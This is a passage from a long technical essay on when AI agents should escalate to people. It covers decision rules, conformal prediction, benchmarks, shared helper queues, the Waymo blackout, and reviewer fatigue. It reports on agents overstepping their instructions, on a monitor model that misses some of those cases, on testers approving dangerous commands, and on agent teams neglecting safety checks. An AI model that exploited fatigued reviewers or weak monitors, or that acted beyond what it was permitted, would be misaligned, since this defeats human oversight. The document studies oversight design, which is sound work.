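This rule can lead an agent to pass on the tasks it does more reliably and keep the ones it does less reliably. Suppose a mistake loses 200 points and asking a person loses 5. The agent gets 6% of refunds wrong and the person gets 5% wrong, so passing on a refund saves an average of 2 points, less than the 5 lost by asking. On group bookings, the agent gets 3% wrong and the person 0.1%, so passing one on saves an average of 5.8 points. The agent should therefore keep the refunds and pass on the group bookings. A threshold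 on the agent's confidence alone could not produce this rule. But learning it requires records of how the person handled similar cases, and those records go out of date when someone else takes over.

### Conformal prediction and KnowNo

An agent can also decide when to ask without trusting its own probabilities. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) does this with KnowNo, a robot planner that asks a person when more than one option remains plausible. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option a probability.

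KnowNo uses conformal prediction to decide which options are plausible. With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, the method works as follows:

1. Collect 99 example situations and label the right option in each.
2. Give each example a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right option. A high score means the model considered the right option unlikely.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cutoff, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
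4. In a new situation, keep every option whose probability is at least 1 minus the cutoff. Act if exactly one remains, and otherwise ask.

If the cutoff is 0.8, the robot keeps options with a probability of at least 0.2. If the plastic bowl has a probability of 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, it keeps both and asks. If the probabilities are 0.85 and 0.10, it goes ahead with the plastic bowl.

This works because, if the new situation comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its score is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions among theirs. So the score has at least a 90% chance of being at or below the cutoff, in which case the right option is among those kept. The robot then either carries out that option or asks a person, who picks it.

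KnowNo's success guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are inaccurate, but it has to ask for help more often. When Ren and colleagues tried GPT-3.5, the model was biased towards the options labelled D and E. KnowNo still reached its success target of 85% by asking for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for a better model.

For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences. They base each sequence's score on the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole task without the need to multiply step confidences.

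The results are now mainly of historical interest, since the main model was Google's PaLM 2. In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences but had been told only some of them. With a target of 75%, it planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help, but it asked for help in 92% of trials. A simpler rule, which added options until their probabilities reached a set total, asked in every trial.

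The guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out its plans, but in a real kitchen it chose the right plan 87% of the time and completed only 76% of tasks. Newer models would probably need less help with some of these instructions, but even a more capable model can't tell which bowl a person means if the instruction is ambiguous.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it is an average over both situations and possible sets of examples. A robot could meet a 90% target by keeping the right option in 95% of common situations but only 45% of the rarest tenth. With 99 examples, about one set in a hundred would reduce the true rate to 82% or less. To guard against such unlucky sets, Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and a stricter cutoff.

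Novelty is a bigger problem because conformal prediction depends on new situations resembling those used for calibration. The later robot monitors SAFE and SAFECAST have the same problem. Suppose an airline calibrates its booking agent on last year's requests, and then a strike produces a new kind of request that makes up a fifth of the total. If the agent keeps the right option in only half of these, its overall rate falls from 90% to 82%, but the rate for travellers affected by the strike is 50%. The method doesn't detect the change, so the cutoff stays the same and the agent asks about a strike request only if the model happens to spread its probability over several options.

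Ren and colleagues also assume that the helper always answers faithfully, so any mistakes the helper makes are in addition to the 10%.

### A running belief about success

KnowNo decides whether to ask before each step. The method Shaikh proposes, Bayesian self-escalation, lets a small model hand over to a larger one partway through writing an answer. It keeps a running estimate of the chance that the finished answer will be right and updates it after every token, using signals such as how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are:

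New odds of success = old odds × (frequency of the signal in successful runs ÷ its frequency in failed runs)

A 60% belief that a run will succeed corresponds to odds of 1.5. If the next signal is twice as common in failed runs, the odds fall to 0.75 and the belief to 43%. A second such signal reduces the belief to 27%. The signal frequencies come from earlier runs with known outcomes, so the method doesn't treat uncertainty about the next word as a probability of failure. The method assumes that the signals are independent, which is false for neighbouring tokens. In a simulation with correlated signals, it performed slightly worse but still worked.

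At the last step, the model should hand over if its belief is below 1 − *h* − *c* ÷ *L*, which is the rule for a fallible helper in another form. Before then, waiting is useful because the next token may resolve the model's uncertainty. In Shaikh's main simulation, the larger model was right 90% of the time, and the penalty for consulting it was 15% of the penalty for a wrong answer. The final threshold was therefore 75%, but the best thresholds before the last step were 2–8%. A rule that ignored the value of waiting began with a threshold of 83%. Since the initial belief was 60%, that rule handed over 62% of questions after a single token.

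This patience makes sense for text because writing another token does no harm. But a booking agent's next step may be to cancel the old ticket, so continuing to act while it waits for more evidence could be very expensive.

Shaikh also proves a limit on the extra loss that inaccurate beliefs can cause. When the threshold is set where continuing and handing over have the same expected loss, the average extra loss is at most *L* times the average error in the belief. If a wrong action loses 200 points and the belief is off by an average of 2 percentage points, the extra loss is at most 4 points per decision, which is nearly as much as the agent would lose by asking a question every time.

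Shaikh published three predictions before running any real models, then tested them using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on 257 short programming tasks. The small model alone solved 62% of the tasks. When it handed a task to the larger model as soon as its belief that it would succeed fell below 50%, overall accuracy rose to 75%. It handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer.

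The first prediction was that this would beat other ways of choosing between the models with the same compute. It did beat a rule that decides only after the small model finishes, which needed about 43% more tokens for the same accuracy. But the published plan also listed a router that picks a model before either starts as a method to compare against, and the test didn't include one.

The policy generated about as many tokens in total as the small model did alone. But each token from the larger model takes over four times as much computation, so the policy would use roughly twice as much compute as the small model alone, rather than essentially the same amount, as Shaikh describes it. That is still less than deciding afterwards.

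The second prediction was that the belief would become better at distinguishing successes from failures as the answer progressed. This held up well, with the AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.76.

The third was that the method's advantage would shrink as its calibration got worse. Shaikh didn't test this on real models, so it has been neither confirmed nor refuted. In the simulation, making 30% of failures look like successes reduced accuracy from 95% to 86%. The small model also handed over 37% of cases instead of 47%, even though it needed more help.

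The real test used one fixed threshold throughout, so it provides no evidence about the more elaborate schedule of thresholds that the theory recommends.

### Can asking for help prevent catastrophe?

Most mathematical theories of learning assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, the agent meets a new input at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what to do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe (irreparable harm), and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these chances, so small risks add up. An agent with a 0.01% chance of catastrophe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 10,000 steps.

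Their first result is negative. If the share of steps on which the agent asks for help falls towards zero over time, then in the worst case the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small regions, each with its own safe action. Asking in one region reveals nothing about the others, and there are far more regions than questions, so the agent has to guess in most of them.

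The positive result needs further assumptions. The mentor's way of choosing actions must belong to a known class of rules that is simple enough to learn. For some classes, the inputs also mustn't be too concentrated in a small region. Finally, what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

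Here π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, a) is the chance that action a avoids catastrophe for that input. L is now a constant that limits how quickly safety can change with distance, rather than the loss from a mistake. The left side is the safety lost by using the mentor's action for x′ when the input is x. Both the impossibility proof and the positive result assume local generalization, so that assumption is not enough for the positive result without the limit on how complicated the mentor's rule can be.

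Under these assumptions, a fairly simple algorithm works. It mostly follows its best guess about the mentor's rule, and occasionally asks the mentor at random to improve that guess. It also asks whenever it is about to take an action that the mentor has never demonstrated on a similar input. Learning the rule keeps the number of mistakes small, and asking in unfamiliar cases limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

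As the number of steps T grows, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the gap between the two chances shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of steps on which the agent asks shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(4n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe an input.

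These rates are very slow. With one feature and a million steps, the second expression is 0.1. With ten features it is 0.72, and reaching 0.1 would take 10^42 steps. These are worst-case bounds, so real agents might do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee a useful reduction in questions in a practical amount of time.

Avoiding catastrophe also doesn't by itself make an agent useful, since it could often do that by achieving nothing. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards in a world where some actions permanently close off options. Under similar assumptions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its questions become rarer. The agent needs no prior knowledge of its surroundings and no chance to start over.

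In both papers the agent is no safer than its mentor. Local generalization is also doubtful for software agents, because similar requests, such as one for an economy ticket and one for a basic economy ticket, can need different actions. Plaut and colleagues reply that inputs need only be similar under some suitable description. That is true, but the agent still has to measure distance in a way that reflects that description.

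### How well do agents choose the moment?

Anthropic examined 500,000 Claude Code sessions and found that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. As tasks became harder, its questions increased faster than users' interruptions. This suggests that the agent can recognize, to some extent, when it needs help, but it doesn't show that the agent asks at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that some questions may have been unnecessary and that product features may have prompted others.

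The most common reason for interrupting the agent, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. In some of these cases, the agent could presumably have asked first.

Benchmarks can test more directly whether agents ask at the right time, because their designers know what information is missing. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five pieces of essential information from each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. One task was to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". Agents could use a tool to send questions to another language model, which returned a stored answer if the question was about one of the gaps and otherwise replied that the question was irrelevant.

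In the table, a task counts as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Tasks | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps resolved by asking | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
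| GPT-5.3-Codex | Database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | Software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

The models could do most of the tasks when they had the information, so their main weakness was getting it. But the pass rates understate how well they ask, because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. A task has 3.8 gaps on average, so an agent that resolved each one independently 61% of the time would resolve all of them in about 15% of attempts.

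Agents often can't see a gap until they start work. When Trinh and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the description of each database task but no access to the database, the share of gaps it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. Agents required to ask all their questions at the start would therefore miss most of what they need to know.

Trinh and colleagues combine the last two columns by taking their harmonic mean, which they call Ask-F1. The score is meant to penalize agents that ask too much, but it can do so too harshly. On a task with five gaps, an agent that asks 50 questions and resolves four gaps scores 15%. GPT-5.3-Codex scores 22% on the database tasks despite resolving only 14% of gaps. If an agent loses 5 points for each question and 200 for the mistake that each unresolved gap leads to, the first agent loses 450 points. At its average rates, Codex would lose about 870 on the same task. The score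 makes more sense if people's time is scarce or the mistakes do little harm.

Agents do seem able to learn to time their questions better. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning with a reward based on Ask-F1, and it then asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other.

An agent can also write several programs for the same request and ask a question when they behave differently. This can lead to unnecessary questions, because two programs can differ in ways that the client doesn't care about. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that an earlier method of this kind asks many unnecessary questions, while methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary ones. *CONTRA* tries to find questions whose answers would change the program and then filters out the unnecessary ones. With at most five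 questions per task, it had the best combination of relevance and coverage of the methods compared, for agents based on four models.

HiL-Bench may also penalize reasonable but broad questions, because its simulated helper answers only questions aimed at a specific gap. *SWE-Clar* (2026) uses a simulated client that can answer broader questions and correct the agent's interpretations, while a second agent checks the replies for accuracy. It scores what the agent has learned about the requirements separately from whether its software works, which distinguishes an agent that failed to ask from one that asked and then wrote bad code.

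### Escalation between agents

An agent's nearest helper is often another agent. In the Shopify assistant that Xie and colleagues studied, small specialised models return their reasons for abstaining to a large coordinating model. The four categories of reason are useful because each suggests a different response:

| Reason the specialist returns | What the coordinator can do |
|---|---|
| The request has several meanings | Ask the merchant which one is right |
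| The request is clear but lacks information | Find the information or ask for it |
| The specialist lacks the capability | Try another method or explain the limit |
| The request went to the wrong specialist | Send it to the right one |

A bare "I can't do this" would leave the coordinator to guess which of these applied. A plausible but wrong database query would be worse, because the coordinator might assume it was correct. Zhang and colleagues describe how errors can spread through a group of agents this way. Xie and colleagues measured the improvement they report by grading the specialists' replies, so it doesn't show how often the coordinator used the reasons well.

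A specialist agent can report a problem only if it notices one, and dividing a task among specialists can make them less likely to notice. If one agent searches for flights, another cancels tickets and a third takes payment, each may do its job correctly without any of them checking that the traveller still has a seat.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) found a similar problem in teams of Claude models. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set two goals that couldn't both be met: catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager divided it among eight coders.

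The teams' programs generally caught fewer cases. The gap was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But more capable models don't always make worse teams. On a task to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, where each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did. After adjusting for the model used, single agents caught 24 percentage points more cases than teams. Accounting for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points. This is good evidence but not proof, because the experiment didn't vary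 the behaviours directly. The language model that labelled them also had access to the outcome of each run, although it had to quote evidence from the transcripts. The same behaviours explained much less for the recommender.

One remedy they tried was an escalation rule that required any coder with a safety concern to report it to the manager. The rule didn't reliably close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety or having agents review each other's work. A likely reason is that a coder who never runs the complete program has no concern to report.

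Appointing one coder as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the finished system and could change any file, so it had a reason to look for problems and the power to fix them. The most reliable remedy combined a lead with a safety document that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. The document had little effect on how often teams tested the program or found problems, so Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made the coders' individual decisions more cautious.

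All the teams consisted of Claude models, and other companies' models may divide responsibility differently. For the booking agents, the equivalent would be to make one agent responsible for whether the traveller ends up with a ticket and let it block any of the others from cancelling.

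## Saturation: when too many requests for help arrive at once

The rule for when to ask treats the loss from asking as fixed, for example at 5 points per question. That is reasonable for one agent with a helper to itself. If many agents share a few helpers, each request makes the others wait longer, so the loss from asking depends on how many agents are asking. At some point the helpers reach saturation and can't respond to more requests.

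### A queue with one reviewer

Suppose a company's booking agents send every doubtful refund to one supervisor, who takes a minute on average to decide and so can handle 60 requests an hour. If requests arrive at random and independently, and handling times vary in the standard (exponential) way, then:

Average time to resolution = 1 ÷ (requests the supervisor can handle per hour − requests arriving per hour)

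| Requests per hour | Supervisor's time in use | Average time to resolution | Delay that one more request causes the others, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 45 | 75% | 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 57 | 95% | 20 minutes | 6 hours 20 minutes |
| 59 | 98% | 1 hour | 59 hours |

Going from 45 to 57 requests an hour increases the work by about a quarter and makes the average time five times as long. Above 60 an hour, the queue grows without limit. At 90 an hour, for example, it grows by 30 requests every hour.

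At 57 requests an hour, an agent that considers only its own case would count its 20-minute wait but overlook the more than six hours of delay its request causes others. With a 200-point penalty for a wrong action and a helper who errs 1% of the time, as before, the agent should ask when its chance of error exceeds 3.5% if asking loses 5 points, and 26% if asking loses 50.

Sharing a larger pool of helpers can shorten the wait. With 70 supervisors on one queue, each busy 95% of the time, a request would wait about 10 seconds before somebody picked it up, compared with 19 minutes for the lone supervisor. But this calculation also assumes that requests arrive independently.

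### Requests with a common cause

If the same 45 requests an hour arrived in groups of 15, at random moments about three times an hour, the lone supervisor's average time to resolution would rise from 4 minutes to 32.

In *Beyond Safety Drivers*, Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019) studied this effect in a model of a remote support center for driverless cars. In the model, an unsure car sends out many simulated versions of the road ahead at once for different people to assess. They found that these batches strongly affect how many staff the center needs, and that remote support needs far fewer people than putting a safety driver in every car. However, their staffing formulas assume that different cars run into trouble independently.

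A single event can leave many agents unsure at once. Suppose booking agents are handling 1,000 conversations and normally send their supervisor 20 requests an hour. Volcanic ash closes the airport, and the agents in half of these conversations need to know whether the airline will pay for a ferry. The supervisor receives 500 requests, and the last traveller waits more than eight hours, even though each agent was right to ask, given its own case alone.

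### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo programs its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go. Waymo (2026) explains in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission that cars wait for the answer.

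In a letter released by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo writes that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions before a person replies. A slow answer to one of those questions does little harm. Requests at dark traffic signals are unusual because a delay can leave a car standing in an intersection.

Waymo's filing gives this sequence of events:

- **12 PM:** The first signals fail. For several hours the cars have no notable trouble with them.
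- **3 PM:** Waymo starts returning some cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power.
- **5 PM:** Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual level. Answers slow down, and some cars stay where they are.
- **5:55 PM:** Waymo suspends the service and speeds up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The count includes stops caused by congestion or other drivers' erratic behaviour, as well as stops at dark signals.

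The figure is the number of stops, not vehicles, and averages almost two per car. Some public accounts give it as the number of vehicles. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, nearly twice as many as were in the area.

The 96% figure is less reassuring than it looks because a car that blocks a street for 40 minutes before driving on counts the same as one that moves after two minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

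### What the city recorded

Waymo told the regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The city's transport agency gave details a month later in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). It identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six the Saturday before. Three affected the fire department:

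- Firefighters arriving at the substation fire had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews.
- A stationary car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building.

Waymo cars also blocked city transit vehicles in seven incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. From Waymo's percentages, SFMTA inferred that people had to retrieve as many as 64 cars. SFCTA puts the number at 63 or more.

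The two accounts are mostly compatible, because a few blocked crews out of 1,593 stops can still be very serious. SFMTA concedes that its records cannot cleanly separate the effects of the cars from those of the outage, and it believes the records undercount incidents because staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, while the city documented at least four.

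Waymo's telephone hotline for first responders was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers had the information Waymo most needed, which was which cars were in the way of an ambulance or a fire engine. They had already struggled to get an effective response from the hotline in June 2025.

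### Was it a shortage of people?

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure", not an apparent fault in the cars' software. He said Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published days after the outage, similarly describes a "concentrated spike" in requests that created a backlog. It adds that the rule about asking for confirmation dated from the company's early deployment and had worked in smaller outages. The software followed a rule that no longer suited the size of the fleet, so it is not very clear whether to call this a software fault or a management failure.

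The published numbers don't fully explain the backlog. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 people could give 8,400 answers an hour, while Waymo's cars successfully crossed only a little over 7,000 dark signals during the whole day.

Several factors could explain why 70 people were not enough. They also serve other cities, and each can answer only the kinds of request they are certified for. Fewer may have been on duty in December, and cars stuck in traffic may have sent repeated requests.

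Another explanation, which Smith suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, is that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests can make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so helping one car might achieve nothing until another had moved. Smith suspects this is hard to manage if the system treats each car as independent. Smith presents these ideas as speculation, and only Waymo's queue records could test them.

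### Telling the cars about a blackout

Waymo has since added an alert that warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. The company can also mark an area as having lost power, which gives the cars there more context. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes a Waymo director as saying that cars in a region-wide outage "don't even need to reach out" at dark signals.

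The alert only gives staff more time to act, whereas marking the area deals with the common cause by replacing hundreds of nearly identical questions with one decision. But cars that ask less often may make mistakes that asking would have prevented. Suppose, using invented figures, that a car alone would misjudge one dark signal in 1,000 and that a remote worker would catch nine in ten of those mistakes. Over 7,000 crossings, the fleet would make about seven mistakes without confirmation and fewer than one with it. Six extra mistakes might be acceptable to keep the streets clear, but not if they caused serious collisions.

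The real rates are not public. Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their cars request help, and all of them refused to say. Waymo also gave no figure for how often a person's answer changes what the car does. Confirmation from a person does not guarantee safety. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office, cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker.

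A shared answer can also be wrong in a particular place. During the outage, police directed traffic by hand at some intersections, where a car would be wrong to follow the rules for a four-way stop. If the software handled such scenes badly, every car in the area could repeat the error.

Marking blackouts also doesn't help with other events that disable many cars at once. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars were stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display, and some lost power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Nothing in the article suggests that too many requests for help caused this.

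### Comparing the remedies

To compare the main options in the ash cloud example, suppose the 500 requests arrive within a few minutes, each takes the supervisor one minute, and 20 are urgent because the traveller is about to lose the last seat on another route.

| Remedy | Average wait | Average wait if urgent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 h 10 min | 4 h 10 min | – |
| A second supervisor | 2 h 5 min | 2 h 5 min | Little for them to do on ordinary days |
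| Triage, with urgent requests first | 4 h 10 min | 10 min | Somebody has to know which requests are urgent |
| A shared answer that takes 10 minutes and settles 400 requests | 20 min | 20 min | A wrong answer is wrong 400 times |
| A request budget that admits only the 100 cases with most at stake | 50 min | 50 min | The agents handle 400 cases without help |
| Withdrawal after the first 100 requests | 50 min | 50 min, if admitted | 400 travellers have to go elsewhere |

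Adding staff is the least efficient way to handle a rare surge in requests. If all 829 cars had requested help at once and each request took 30 seconds to answer, Waymo would have needed more than 200 people to answer them all within two minutes, about three times as many as it had on duty for all its cities.

Triage can greatly reduce the harm, even though it does not shorten the queue. Waymo told the March hearing that it was creating a triage system. To work in a blackout, the system would need information from the emergency hotline, since a car may not detect that an ambulance two streets away is trying to get past.

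A request budget limits how many questions agents can ask, and the best limit changes with the queue. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, examined this problem for social media, where Facebook reported about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. They argue that fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time when few posts arrive and swamp them when many do. In simplified form, their rule is:

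Ask only if *w* × expected loss without review > number of similar cases already waiting

The weight *w* sets how much a loss counts relative to a delay. If *w* is 1, an agent that expects to lose 8 points without review asks for help when fewer than eight similar cases are waiting, while one that expects to lose 2 points asks only when fewer than two are. Lykouris and Weng prove that, as posts stay in view longer, the rule's losses grow much more slowly than those of a system that relies on AI alone or sends everything to people.

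A limit on requests for help is only as safe as what the agent does without an answer. Moderation software that cannot ask still has to keep the post or remove it, and a car that cannot ask still has to cross the intersection or find somewhere to stop.

Withdrawal works best early, because a backlog outlasts the surge that caused it. If the lone supervisor can handle 60 requests an hour but receives 90 an hour for 55 minutes, about 28 are left waiting. Even if arrivals then fall to 30 an hour, the queue takes another 55 minutes to clear. Such a backlog may partly explain why most of the reports to the city came between 6 and 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended the service. Another possible reason is that the recalled cars still had to drive through the blackout.

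Suspending service too readily also has drawbacks, since people need transport in an emergency. Waymo has continued to suspend service, for instance in San Francisco during a storm in November 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

Shared answers and triage seem the most worthwhile options for a fleet whose agents often run into the same problem at the same time. Withdrawal is the fallback for events nobody has an answer to yet.

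### Approving without looking

While a software agent waits for approval, a traveller can lose a seat, though the delay doesn't usually block a street. Overload can also cause mistakes instead of delays, because reviewers can clear a queue quickly by approving everything. Lykouris and Weng exclude this possibility by assuming that reviewers judge correctly however long the queue gets.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code for public software projects. The share they approved rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, and their comments fell by 22%. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of the period to 13.5 hours in the second. Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains this best.

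The evidence for that is suggestive at most. Reviewers have less to comment on when they approve, so the drop in comments may largely reflect the rise in approvals. The agents' code may also have improved, and the study had no direct measure of its quality. But a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, and better code alone would not produce that pattern.

In an experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with Claude Code and replaced one of its permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

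Fatigue seems to explain only part of the problem, since more than four in five testers approved the command even early on. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Those who saw more than 50 requests may also have differed from the rest, perhaps by clicking faster. Anthropic published the results to support a change to its product, so an independent replication would be valuable.

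In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do push back when a request gives them enough information to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a file called "setup.py" doesn't show what the file will do.

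Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an alternative that works as a form of triage. Harmless actions such as reading files go ahead, and a separate model checks the riskier ones. If that model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. The system involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

In Anthropic's tests, the checking model blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so even if every block went to a person, there would be only about four interruptions per 1,000 actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In the experiment with the paid testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. But because the same model checks everyone's agents, any kind of command it misses will get through for all of them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes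 changes themselves.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that requests should show whether an action can be undone, and include stronger warnings or a further confirmation if it can't. A booking agent could then search freely and ask only before it cancels a ticket, leaving the supervisor with fewer, more important decisions.

A company may not notice that its reviewers are saturated, because reviewers who approve every request without reading it keep the queue short. Anthropic's experiment suggests that the company could check by occasionally inserting fake dangerous requests, which do nothing if approved, and tracking how many the reviewers reject as the workload rises.

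## Handover: when a person takes over a task already in trouble

A supervisor with no queue at all can still fail to rescue a task. Approving a refund takes one decision. Taking over a half-finished rebooking means working out what the agent has done, what went wrong and what is still possible, perhaps while the last seat is selling. This kind of transfer, a handover, can work only if:

Time left before harm > time to reach the person + time to understand + time to act

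Suppose the agent is holding the last seat for 15 minutes. The supervisor picks up the case after 4 minutes, needs 10 to read the conversation and 2 to book, and finishes a minute too late. If understanding the case took only 3 minutes, the supervisor would finish with 6 minutes to spare.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic explanation of why understanding takes so long comes from a psychologist, Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, who studied industrial plants and drew examples from aircraft. The argument runs as follows:

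1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator with the ones they can't. The leftovers are an arbitrary collection and tend to include the hardest cases.
2. Skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting, but after a long spell of only watching, the same person may overshoot and correct repeatedly, like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often.
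3. People usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which calls for more skill than normal running does.
4. Good decisions depend on knowing the current state of the process. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act at once can't do this.
5. People are bad at watching for rare faults. Even motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

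Bainbridge concludes that automation gives operators a job that only someone already in control could do. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

Not every premise of the argument applies to AI agents. A booking agent may hand over a case because it lacks authority, or because it fails at something most people find easy, so the cases it hands over are not always hard for people. The argument is also strongest when a person has only minutes or seconds to act. Bainbridge accepts that people can be impressive problem solvers when nobody is rushing them, and a supervisor who has until tomorrow to settle a refund can read the whole log.

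Bainbridge also objects to graceful degradation in machines because a gradual decline is hard to spot, and writes that "automatic systems should fail obviously". A system can degrade gracefully and still fail obviously if it gives up functions one at a time and announces each loss. For example, a booking agent that stops selling tickets when the payment tool fails should alert the supervisor immediately, so that nobody has to infer the fault from falling sales.

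### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected when the readings stopped agreeing. The final report by France's air accident investigators, the BEA, gives this sequence:

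| Time after disconnection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The aircraft starts to roll. One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose sharply. |
| 11 seconds | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" and soon starts reading out fault messages. |
| 45 seconds | Unable to make sense of the fault, the second copilot starts calling the captain. |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. |
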